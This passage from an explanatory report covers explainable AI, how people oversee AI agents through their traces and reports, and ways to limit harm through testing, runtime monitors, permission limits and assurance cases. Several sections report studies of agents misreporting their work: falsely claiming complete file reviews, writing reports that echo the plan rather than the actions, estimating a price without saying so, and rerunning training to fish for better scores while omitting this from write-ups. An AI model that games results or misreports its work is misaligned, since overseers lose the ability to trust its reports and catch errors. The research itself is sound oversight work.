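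Showing the same explanations every time helped less and sometimes did harm. When doctors always saw arguments for the assistant's diagnosis, they became less accurate. This fits the experiment with Theta, where a supporting explanation made people more willing to agree with an answer, whatever it was. That helps people who are too sceptical but is dangerous for those who already trust the system too much.

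Each group had only 20 doctors or 30 laypeople. People who got a supporting argument also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so the wait may have produced some of the benefit. The assistant would be harder to use in practice because it relied on people reporting their trust after every problem. The researchers tried to estimate trust from behaviour instead, but could not do so accurately enough. A 15-second wait would also take up a large part of the time available to the car's remote supervisor.

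### Should researchers move beyond explainable AI?

Disappointing results like these have led some researchers to propose abandoning a large part of the field. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), a group of about 50 from universities and companies, argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that further attempts to reform the field might only add to its confusion. They object to post-hoc explanation of opaque models as a way to earn users' trust, but not to interpretable models, and they accept that explanation tools can help developers find faults.

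Like Rudin, they object that a simpler second model can't fully match the opaque one it is meant to explain. They would instead have qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify its performance without claiming to explain how it works. Research into a model's internals would continue as technical analysis for specialists.

Most of the positive results above don't count against this proposal, because they have little to do with explaining how a system works. Links to sources let people check a fact, and contradictions let them reject an argument. The doctors' assistant is an even clearer case. Software drew its diagnoses at random, with a set chance of being right, and a separate language model wrote arguments for and against them. Those arguments could not have described how the assistant reached its diagnoses, but they still helped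 by making people think again about the patient.

The feature attributions in the dropout study are the kind that Afroogh and colleagues want to abandon, and they did little to help people separate good suggestions from bad. The best evidence against abandoning such explanations is the house-price experiment, in which researchers changed SHAP to highlight information that people lacked, and people's estimates improved. This suggests that a post-hoc explanation can work when someone has first established what the person is missing, which few developers do.

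Certification can show that a car's needless stops are rare, or that they become more frequent in fog, but it can't show the supervisor whether a particular stop is needless. The fifth group in the skin-cancer study received a warning similar to what a certifier might publish about a model's limits, and it had only a small effect on calibration. A passenger with no brake pedal may need little more than a certificate, but the supervisor also needs a way to check the car's message, such as a live picture of the road, and enough time to look at it.

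## Can people oversee AI agents from the traces they leave?

The car's supervisor has to judge one stop, and a live picture of the road shows most of what they need to know. Someone who asks an AI agent to compare insurance policies or repair a program has to judge a long series of actions, usually after the agent has finished. They rely on its trace, the record of plans, steps and stated reasons that the agent shows them.

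### What an agent shows its user

Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research program that operates a web browser, produces a typical trace, which *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes. The agent first lists the steps it plans to take. As it works, it adds a line of text for each action, a short summary of each group of actions, and screenshots of the browser. It then writes a final answer. A coding agent typically shows a *diff*, a list of the lines of code it added and removed, instead of screenshots.

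The agent's language model writes the plan, the reasons and the final summary, and these may not be faithful, just as a chain of thought may not be. The list of actions is more reliable because the software around the model records each action as it happens.

An agent's trace can be long. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 real sessions with coding agents. They contained 355,942 actions, an average of about 65 per session, excluding sessions with none. If each action independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, a 65-action session would have a 48% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99⁶⁵). A user who spent ten seconds checking each action would need about 11 minutes to review the session.

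Explaining one decision is easier than explaining a long task, partly because the user knows which decision needs explaining. During a long task, an agent makes many choices the user doesn't know about, and it can work faster than anyone can review. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) argues that reviewers then start approving changes without really examining them, and that a diff hides the planning and searching behind each change.

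### Three studies of a web agent

In the first of three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched 12 people supervise Magentic-UI on three tasks at once. All worked for a large technology company and were familiar with agents. They could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again, so the failures below belong to the person and the agent together. The counts leave out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

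- Adding a Hawaiian pizza to an online shopping cart went wrong in 1 of 9 attempts.
- Listing every tuna appetizer on a recipe site went wrong in 5 of 10.
- Working out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium went wrong in 10 of 12.

In the failed pizza order, the trace listed three added items and the participant believed it, but the agent had added only two. Most of the wrong recipe lists came from runs in which the agent never scrolled to the appetizer section. In the aquarium task, the agent failed six times to find the price for a child and estimated it instead. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price.

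Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter versions. The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The *citation* version gave a written answer and a brief account of the process, with key phrases linked to screenshots. The *specification* version listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used these versions to judge finished tasks. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

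| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 9.0 minutes |

The best and worst designs differ by only six judgments, and each design had its own three tasks, so some of the difference may be due to the tasks. People also spent the most time on the specification. But their comments suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. "Find the child's price" is a sensible step, and a flowchart shows it the same way whether the agent found the price or guessed it.

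The interface in the third study combined the checklist and the assumptions with the full trace, and linked each item to highlighted text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original trace and four with the new interface, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
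| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The researchers report each difference as an effect size, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. People caught errors 41 seconds faster, and their times varied by about 62 seconds, which gives an effect size of −0.65 (95% interval −1.54 to 0.12) after a correction for small samples. The effect on accuracy was negligible, at 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94). The effect on confidence when people missed an error was large, at 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88). All three figures are uncertain because the study had so few people.

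The new interface slightly improved accuracy but did not help people catch more errors. The published averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers. With the original trace, people were clearly less confident about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones. With the new interface, they were about equally confident in both, so their confidence was no longer a useful sign of which answers to check again.

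The ticks may have caused this. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand, following the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent had wrongly reported in its trace that it met it.

The agents in the second and third studies ran on GPT-4o and GPT-5. Newer agents make fewer mistakes, but people still need to check them. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

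### Agreeing on a plan first

People could instead check an agent's plan before it acts, when there is much less to read and mistakes are easier to fix. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments, in a simulated environment. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out with software tools. The researchers studied how taking part in the planning, the execution or both affected people's trust and the results.

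Taking part helped people repair flawed plans and fix errors during execution, which could improve the results, but it did not calibrate their trust in them. It also took a lot of mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions. On some tasks, their changes made the plan worse.

He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. In the aquarium task, for example, a good plan would be to find the daily prices, multiply by four visits, find the price of the annual passes and subtract. A user could check every line and still get the wrong answer, because the error came later, when the agent couldn't find a price and made one up. Reviewing a plan shows whether the agent has understood the task, but it can't show how the agent will handle unforeseen problems.

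### How developers oversee coding agents

Software developers have more experience overseeing AI agents than most people. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at least once a week. The developers did most of their oversight before or after the agent worked. They wrote standing instructions, split tasks into small pieces, agreed on plans and reviewed the finished code. They rarely watched the agent at work, and most never chose to look at its reasoning.

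Reviewing the code was hard because they had not written it. After each correction they also felt they had to review all of it again, in case the agent had changed something else. Many relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agreed plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd.
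- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

One developer did read and approve every line, because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts others took as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. The shortcuts may well be worth the risk for small tasks, but they are riskier with agents that work for hours. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and the interviews date from mid-2025, when these developers mostly gave agents small tasks.

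The results from Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich make the first shortcut look unsafe. They turned each session's plan *P*, log of actions *L* and final report *R* into sequences of six broad types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then measured how much of the report's sequence also appears in another record *X*, in the same order:

*C*(*R*, *X*) = LCS(*R*, *X*) / |*R*|,

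where |*R*| is the number of steps in the report and LCS is the length of the longest sequence that the two records share. The difference *C*(*R*, *P*) − *C*(*R*, *L*) is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the actions. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file and edits it twice but never runs the tests, and then reports reading, editing and testing. The report matches the plan completely (3/3) and the log only partly (2/3), so the difference is ⅓.

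Overall, agents' reports did not resemble their plans more than their actions. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than its actions. A developer who compares the report with the plan is therefore most likely to be misled when the agent didn't follow the plan. The measure is crude, because it ignores which file the agent read or edited, and a language model extracted the plans with about 81% precision.

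The reports also mentioned only about one action in eleven. A summary is meant to omit most of the detail, but the reports covered no more of the work in sessions that later needed human correction than in other sessions, so readers can't tell from a report's coverage that a session may need correcting.

### Reports that overstate the work

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents accurately report how much they have done. They asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example to audit a billing service's security, and to report how they did the review. The files were short enough for every model to read in full. Software checked the log and counted a file as read if the model had received even one line found only in that file.

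Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). They admitted the gap in 152 of those runs, didn't mention it in 213 and falsely claimed a complete review in 409, so they failed to disclose 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed defects planted in the files about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

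Serious cases seem much rarer in everyday use. Zhang (2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, as reported in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. Smyth and colleagues used a broader measure, counting any unread file that an agent didn't disclose, and they chose tasks that give agents a reason to skip files. The rate for long reviews is probably closer to their figure than the rate for small fixes is.

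Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found that when an agent later admitted its report was wrong, sorting out the problem took another 4.3 messages from the user and about 13 minutes on average. Overstated success was the most common kind of false report.

A report can also mislead without containing a false statement. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing time to invent a better way to train AI models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that both agents struggled and began repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of one point across runs, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average.

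The transcripts show that both models recognised that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 wrote that it was rerunning the training "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work those methods built on. A reader could have discovered all this only from the full trace.

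### What would make the work easier to check?

The simplest improvement is for agents to state their assumptions. A line like "I could not find the child's price, so I estimated it" would have exposed the most common aquarium error. Participants in the Microsoft studies praised the lists of assumptions, and some used them to find mistakes, but the researchers had written those lists themselves. An agent writing its own list may leave out assumptions it did not recognise as assumptions. Ticked requirements are riskier because they encourage the user to stop checking. It would be safer to leave a requirement unticked until evidence other than the agent's own account confirms it.

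Links from claims to evidence can provide that confirmation. If a report states that the agent read a file, software can search the log for that action, as Smyth and colleagues did. Links can also work on a very large scale. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which research agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to their source files.

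But a link shows only that a claim has a source. Sol's best score came from a real training run, so a link to that run would have made the result look more solid. The ledger would also have to list the runs the agent did not report. Someone also has to follow the links. The new Microsoft interface had many links, and people often checked the arithmetic but missed an error elsewhere.

Users can avoid much of this reading by running tests to see what the program does. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code at all. That standard is hard to meet, because tests can miss broken design rules. *Beyond the 'Diff'* gives the example of an agent that speeds up a product catalogue by querying the database directly, although the company's design rules require all queries to go through one module. The program passes every test because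 no test covers that rule.

*Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) describes a simulated software company in which the requirements for each assignment were scattered among 26 simulated colleagues and sometimes conflicted. The two best agents passed about 63% of the tests but fully completed fewer than 8% of their assignments. Passing tests are better evidence than a confident summary, provided that the agent did not choose the tests and the user remembers what they don't cover.

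Another model can read a whole trace without tiring, and models have become much better at finding errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured the share of errors that models found in research papers that evaluate public policies. On papers with a single error each, this share rose from about 30% with the first reasoning models to 99% in July 2026.

Checking an agent's account of its own work may be harder. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model compare agents' claims with their logs, it accepted 37 of the 63 claims that human coding had found unsupported. They drew no conclusions from its verdicts. A stronger model would probably do better, but it would also need the right material. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) covers a study of 135 AI-written papers that showed the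 limits of checking only the final manuscript. In the experiment Maier describes, agents checked work reliably when they ran the code. A reviewing model should therefore get the log, the files and the means to repeat the work, as well as the report.

Even a perfect reviewer could not settle every question. For example, the aquarium charged different prices on different days. Of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average, one the highest price and one the weekend price. One of them also saw that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided that five was "probably good enough."

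## How can the harm from unexplained parts be limited?

Nobody can fully explain the neural network that scored the obstacle, and most people who use an AI agent will never read its whole trace. People may still be able to rely on such systems safely if, as has long been the practice in medicine, somebody has tested them thoroughly and limited the damage they can do when they are wrong.

### The case for relying on what works

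In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued against requiring medical AI to be explainable. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and that they have prescribed lithium for mood disorders for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Experience and trials had shown that both drugs helped, which he considered reason enough to use them. London added that plausible explanations can do harm. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false.

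If a hospital rejects the more accurate of two systems because nobody understands how it works, some patients will go undiagnosed. London therefore called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". But London wanted developers to test opaque systems on data from several places and compare them with usual care in trials, and wanted regulators to approve them for specific tasks, much as they approve a drug for specific conditions.

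Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, objects that AI systems differ from drugs because a drug doesn't make decisions. A doctor may not know how lithium works but can explain why they prescribed it, for instance because it helped similar patients in trials. An AI system that makes a diagnosis takes over part of the doctor's reasoning, and we normally expect reasons for a diagnosis. The objection is fair, but a doctor who follows a well-tested system can give the same kind of reason as for lithium, that the system was right about similar patients in a trial. The doctor still can't explain why the system gave this result for this patient.

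Buijsman also answers three other arguments that explanation is unnecessary:

- Robbins argues that an explanation helps only if people already know which reasons are good ones, in which case they could write those reasons into an ordinary program. Buijsman replies that people can often recognise good reasons without being able to write complete rules. Most of us can tell whether somebody drives well, but nobody has managed to write down all the rules of good driving.
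- Durán and Jongsma argue that an explanation tool needs explaining too, and so does the tool that explains it, without end. Buijsman replies that some explanations don't need this. An analyst can check a counterfactual by running the original model.
- Krishnan argues that other tools can do what people want explanations for. For example, software can detect unusual inputs without explaining anything. Buijsman replies that it can't tell the unusual cases that a model handles sensibly from those it gets badly wrong.

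The last reply describes the supervisor's problem with a low familiarity score. But an explanation solves that problem only if the supervisor can judge the explanation. The experiments with Theta and the student predictions suggest that people often can't.

### When an explanation is out of reach

Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, argue that explanation can fail even between honest people who both want it to succeed. They treat explaining as a search. The explainer has to find a concept that the listener already knows and connect the new idea to it. If the explainer has *N* concepts, the listener shares *K* of them, and the explainer tries them in random order, the expected number of attempts is

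*N* / (*K* + 1).

With 1,000 concepts, the search takes 100 attempts on average if 9 are in common and 10 if 99 are. An explainer who learns more while the listener doesn't will need longer, so greater expertise can make explaining harder. Each failed attempt also suggests that the two have less in common than they thought, so at some point it is sensible to give up, even though a good explanation exists. The listener then has to reject the advice or take it on trust. Truong and colleagues recommend basing that trust on track records and independent checks.

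The model shows that explanation can fail, but not that it usually will, because real explainers don't pick concepts at random. A teacher asks what the class already knows, and model reconciliation starts from an estimate of the person's beliefs. The argument is more convincing when time is short. The supervisor has less than a minute, which may allow only one or two attempts.

Truong and colleagues also regard trust as an inferior substitute for understanding. Someone who accepts a conclusion without understanding it can't adapt it to a new situation, and a fluent but false explanation may lead people to trust a system that doesn't deserve it.

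### An opaque system in a breast cancer trial

The best evidence for London's position comes from a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes how a neural network gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which the radiologists could see. The scale was set so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

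Radiologists in the AI group could always see the risk score. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the images unaided and then saw marks on the suspicious areas, each with its own score. The software also flagged the riskiest 1% of examinations, and the radiologists had instructions to call those women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They were not told how the network had arrived at any score.

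Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report the final results for about 106,000 women.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% (95% interval 76.4 to 84.2) | 73.8% (68.9 to 78.3) |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

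Chance would not easily explain the difference in detection, but it could easily explain the difference in cancers found between screenings, where the ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had set out to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and the upper limit of 1.18 just meets that standard.

The AI also saved work. If nine tenths of examinations need one reading and one tenth need two, the average is 1.1 readings instead of 2, a saving of 45%. Lång and colleagues measured a saving of 44.3% in the first 80,000 women.

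So an opaque system helped doctors find more cancers, with much less reading and no increase in false alarms. The trial doesn't show that the doctors needed no explanation, because the marks showed them where to look and they could examine that spot themselves. The score also helped. According to ITN (2025), a medical imaging news outlet, the researchers displayed it to create a "beneficial bias", so that radiologists would be more careful with high-risk examinations and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. The score works much like the warning flag on the car's proposals. The trial can't separate the effect of the marks from that of the scores or the second reader.

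Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue against London in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that an accurate system doesn't necessarily make patients healthier, because doctors may, for instance, ignore results from a system they can't follow. Tate (2021) gives an older example that supports this objection in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*. Software for reading medical images helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments, but in ordinary practice it raised costs without improving detection. The Swedish trial largely answers the objection for its own system, because it tested radiologists and AI together in a working screening programme. However, this applies only to similar clinics, since all the readings took place at one site, most of the radiologists were very experienced, and the trial covered a single round of screening. Gommers said in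 a press statement, quoted by AJMC in *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026), that the results don't support replacing radiologists, since at least one still read every examination.

### Restricting where and how a system acts

London's proposal to approve systems for specific tasks has an equivalent in driving. Engineers define an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as certain streets below 40 km/h in dry weather. Outside those conditions, the car must stop somewhere safe or not set off.

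Restricting a system can reduce harm even if nobody knows why it fails. For example, a car with speed *v* and deceleration *b* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*b*) to brake to a stop. At a moderate deceleration of 4 m/s², it needs 15.4 metres from 40 km/h and 8.7 metres from 30 km/h, so reducing the speed by a quarter cuts the distance by almost half.

For AI agents, the equivalent is a limit on permissions. A coding agent can be allowed to propose a change but not release it, and a shopping agent can be allowed to fill a cart but not pay. Such limits give people time to check the agent's work before it does damage, though they don't make the work easier to check.

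### A runtime monitor for the braking car

A *runtime monitor* is a separate component that watches the system in operation and steps in when a limit is reached. Unlike a restriction set in advance, it can react to a van that is following too closely. In the Simplex architecture, when the monitor steps in, it hands control to a second controller that is much less capable than the main system but simple enough for engineers to prove what it will do.

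Suppose the monitor in the braking car checks the distance ahead every δ seconds. At each check, it has to make sure that the simple controller could still stop the car if the main planner did the worst possible thing until the next check, which is to accelerate as hard as it can. The car therefore needs a clear distance of

*v*δ + ½*a*δ² + (*v* + *a*δ)² / 2*b*,

where *a* is the car's greatest acceleration and *b* is the simple controller's braking. The first two terms are the distance covered before the next check, and the third is the distance needed to stop after it. At 40 km/h, with ten checks a second, *a* at 3 m/s² and *b* at 4 m/s², this comes to 17.4 metres.

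The monitor can also limit the harm from a needless stop. Assume that a van is following 12 metres behind the car at the same speed, and that the monitor has a second rule: with a vehicle close behind, the car may brake harder than 4 m/s² only if something is too near for moderate braking. The stop would then go like this:

1. Simple distance sensors report something 22 metres ahead and the van 12 metres behind. These readings don't pass through the neural network.
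2. The main planner, acting on the obstacle score of 90, orders full braking at 8 m/s².
3. The monitor compares 22 metres with the 17.4 it needs. Moderate braking is enough, so the order breaks the second rule.
4. The monitor disconnects the planner and hands over to the simple controller, which keeps the car in its lane and brakes at 4 m/s². The car stops about 5.5 metres short of the steel plate.
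5. The car stays where it is until the supervisor clears it to continue.

If the van's driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², the van needs 21.4 metres to stop. If the car had braked fully, it would have stopped in 7.7 metres. The van would then have had only 19.7 metres and would have hit the car. When the car brakes moderately, the van has 27.4 metres and stops with 6 metres to spare.

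The monitor makes the stop less dangerous, but the stop is still needless, and nobody has learned why the score was 90. The monitor never overrides the decision to stop, because it cannot determine whether the object is a child.

Engineers can prove that such a car will stop in time for any stationary object, but only by assuming that the sensors measure the distance correctly and the brakes can slow the car at 4 m/s². The brakes may not achieve this on ice, in which case the proof doesn't apply.

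### Handing uncertain cases to people

The Swedish trial sent the riskiest tenth of examinations to a second radiologist. Similarly, a car can stop and refer the decision to its supervisor when its confidence or familiarity score is low. The score doesn't need to come with an explanation, as long as it is lower when the system is more likely to be wrong.

A person needs enough time to take over from an autonomous system. Tate argues that a self-driving car cannot be trustworthy if it suddenly needs its driver to act after hours of boredom, because people are very bad at watching without taking part. It is much better for the car to hand over control after it has stopped.

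There also have to be enough people to respond when many cars need help at once. Suppose one supervisor looks after 30 cars, each car requests help once every three hours, and each request takes a minute. The supervisor is then busy for ten minutes an hour, but if all 30 cars request help at once, the last one waits about half an hour. A similar backlog formed in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis sent so many requests for confirmation that its remote staff fell behind, and some of the cars held up traffic.

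### Making the case that the limits are enough

Somebody has to decide whether these measures together make a system safe enough to use. An *assurance case* sets out the argument for that decision. It starts with a claim about a stated use, divides that claim into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each. Tate describes it as a set of explicit arguments that a system is trustworthy enough for its intended use, including that the people who work with the system will use it correctly.

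For the braking car, the main claim might be that needless stops rarely cause a collision on the approved streets. It could depend on three smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

- The car makes a needless hard stop only once in 10,000 miles, according to its logs.
- A vehicle is following too closely in one of ten such cases, according to traffic data.
- The monitor fails to soften only one stop in 100, according to track tests.

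Multiplying the three gives one dangerous stop in 10 million miles. But this assumes that the three are independent, and rain could affect at least two of them. Puddles reflect the sun and cause more needless stops, while wet roads make it harder for the simple controller to brake as planned. Suppose needless stops and monitor failures are each ten times as common on wet roads. The rate on those roads would then be one dangerous stop in 100,000 miles. If a tenth of all driving is on wet roads, the overall rate is about one in 920,000 miles, and more than nine tenths of the dangerous stops happen on wet roads. An assurance case is useful partly because it puts such assumptions in writing, where a critic can find them. Here, the operator could keep the cars off wet roads or make them drive more slowly there.

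Tate points out that a regulator, an insurer and a passenger won't all find the same argument convincing. When American Airlines brought back the Boeing 737 Max, it publicised that the captain's wife was on the first flight. That may have reassured the public, but it meant nothing to regulators. Tate argues that an explanation belongs in an assurance case only if it gives people better grounds for a claim or helps them rely on the system appropriately.

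Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, starts from the view that nobody will ever fully understand such systems, and sets six conditions for using them responsibly. One of Dykstra's examples is a software update for an automated insulin pump. Applied to the pump, the conditions would mean roughly the following:

| Condition | For the insulin pump |
|---|---|
| Limited scope and stated assumptions | The update is for adults who use a particular glucose sensor |
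| Evidence that others can inspect | Doctors can see the trial results |
| Assigned responsibility | A named person accepts the remaining risk |
| Visible unknowns | The manufacturer lists what it hasn't tested, such as use during pregnancy |
| A way to act | The patient can switch to manual doses |
| Upkeep over time | The manufacturer reviews the case when the sensor or software changes |

These conditions require somebody to know what is not understood about the pump, but not to explain how it chose a dose. Dykstra considers this knowledge especially important for AI agents, because we can question a colleague who approves a change and hold them responsible for it, whereas nobody is responsible for a change an agent approves unless the organisation has decided who should be.

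### How many miles are enough?

Much of the evidence in an assurance case comes from testing, and testing is weakest for rare failures. Suppose a car has the same chance *p* of a certain failure in every mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

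If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n* (the *rule of three*). At that confidence, a million miles without a failure rule out a rate above about three failures per million miles, but not a rate of one per million.

To rule out a failure rate above one per 100 million miles, a fleet needs to drive about 300 million miles without a failure. This would take six years for a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year. A single failure raises the requirement to about 474 million miles, and two raise it to 630 million. Human drivers in the United States have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet needs a record of roughly this length to show that it is no deadlier than they are.

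Waymo has published one of the longest records, covering 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. Even if no one had died in a crash during those miles, the record could only have ruled out a rate above about 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, by the rule of three, which is about twice the human rate. The record is much more informative about common events, such as crashes with serious injuries. Waymo's own comparison found about 90% fewer of these than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is strong evidence that the cars prevent injuries on those streets, but it is weaker evidence about deaths and little evidence about streets or weather the cars have not driven in.

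The miles also came from many versions of the software. Strictly speaking, each update starts a new count, because it may introduce a failure that earlier versions didn't have. Developers can look for such failures in a simulator, but only in situations that somebody has recorded or imagined.

### Releasing in stages and learning from failures

No developer can drive 300 million test miles before carrying passengers, so some of the testing has to happen in use. Developers can use the rule of three to decide how fast to expand. After *n* miles without a failure, the failure rate is probably no higher than 3/*n* per mile, so driving another *n* miles should cause at most about three failures on average. Driving another 10*n* could cause 30. A developer who only doubles the total mileage at each stage therefore limits the harm if the system turns out to be worse than it seemed.

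The Swedish researchers also planned a safety check after the first 80,000 women, requiring a detection rate above 3 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group. The rate was 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the other group, and the trial went on. They also let only radiologists with more than two years' experience read examinations alone.

When something goes wrong, the operator needs a recording and a thorough investigation. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it pulled over. Investigators found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull over after a side impact.

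A test of ordinary length would have revealed this failure if somebody had thought to run it. Once investigators knew the cause, engineers could look for the same error in other kinds of collision. Explaining one accident can teach engineers more than millions of uneventful miles, because the explanation can point to a group of failures that haven't happened yet.

### Where tests and limits fall short

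The Cruise accident also shows the main weakness of runtime monitors. Engineers have to define in advance what counts as danger and which response is safe. Pulling over after a crash is usually safe, and so is braking moderately with a van behind. A monitor can measure distance, speed and force quite easily, but not whether an insurance comparison is misleading. It can block an AI agent's payment above a set amount, but it will let a wrong answer through if no rule describes the error.

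Conditions can also change after testing. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers and found neither agreement on whether medical AI has to be explainable nor a trend towards it. One objection in their review is that trial results carry over to new places less well for AI systems than for drugs. A model for detecting eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but couldn't grade many of the images taken in poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand. Blackman and Veerapen reply that people can foresee such problems by looking at how developers trained and tested a system, and that a sensible-looking explanation doesn't guarantee that a model will work elsewhere. The hospital needed to test the model in its own lighting conditions.

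Even the benefits of AI in breast screening depend on the conditions. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence and artificial intelligence decision support* describes an experiment with 758 examinations, half of which showed cancer. Working in pairs, radiologists found 81% of the cancers without AI and 75% with it. With AI, they missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed without it. But with AI they correctly cleared 86% of the healthy women, compared with 67% without. The developers had adjusted the AI for ordinary screening, where very few women have cancer, so the experiment doesn't contradict the Swedish trial. It shows that a system can make people more cautious in one setting and less cautious in another.

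Tests can also miss a fault because the test data contain the same fault. In a well-known case described by Caruana and colleagues, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The neural network was the most accurate, but a simpler model trained on the same data contained a readable rule that gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could go home would have denied patients with asthma the treatment that lowered their risk.

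More testing on the same records would not have revealed the problem, because the patients with asthma in the test data had also received intensive care. London replies that the model was right about the risk under normal treatment and wrong only for a task it had never been tested on, so each system should be tested for its actual use. This is good advice, but somebody noticed this mistake in time because they could read the rule, and a trial might have revealed it only after patients had died.

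The braking car could have a similar fault. If every steel plate in its training data lay on a dry road, it might have learned to treat dry plates as harmless without learning anything about wet ones. A test fleet in a dry city would still have an excellent record, because it would not encounter wet plates. Engineers might find the gap before the car drives in rain by changing the road surface in a simulator or by looking inside the network.

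### Soldiers, dogs and explanations

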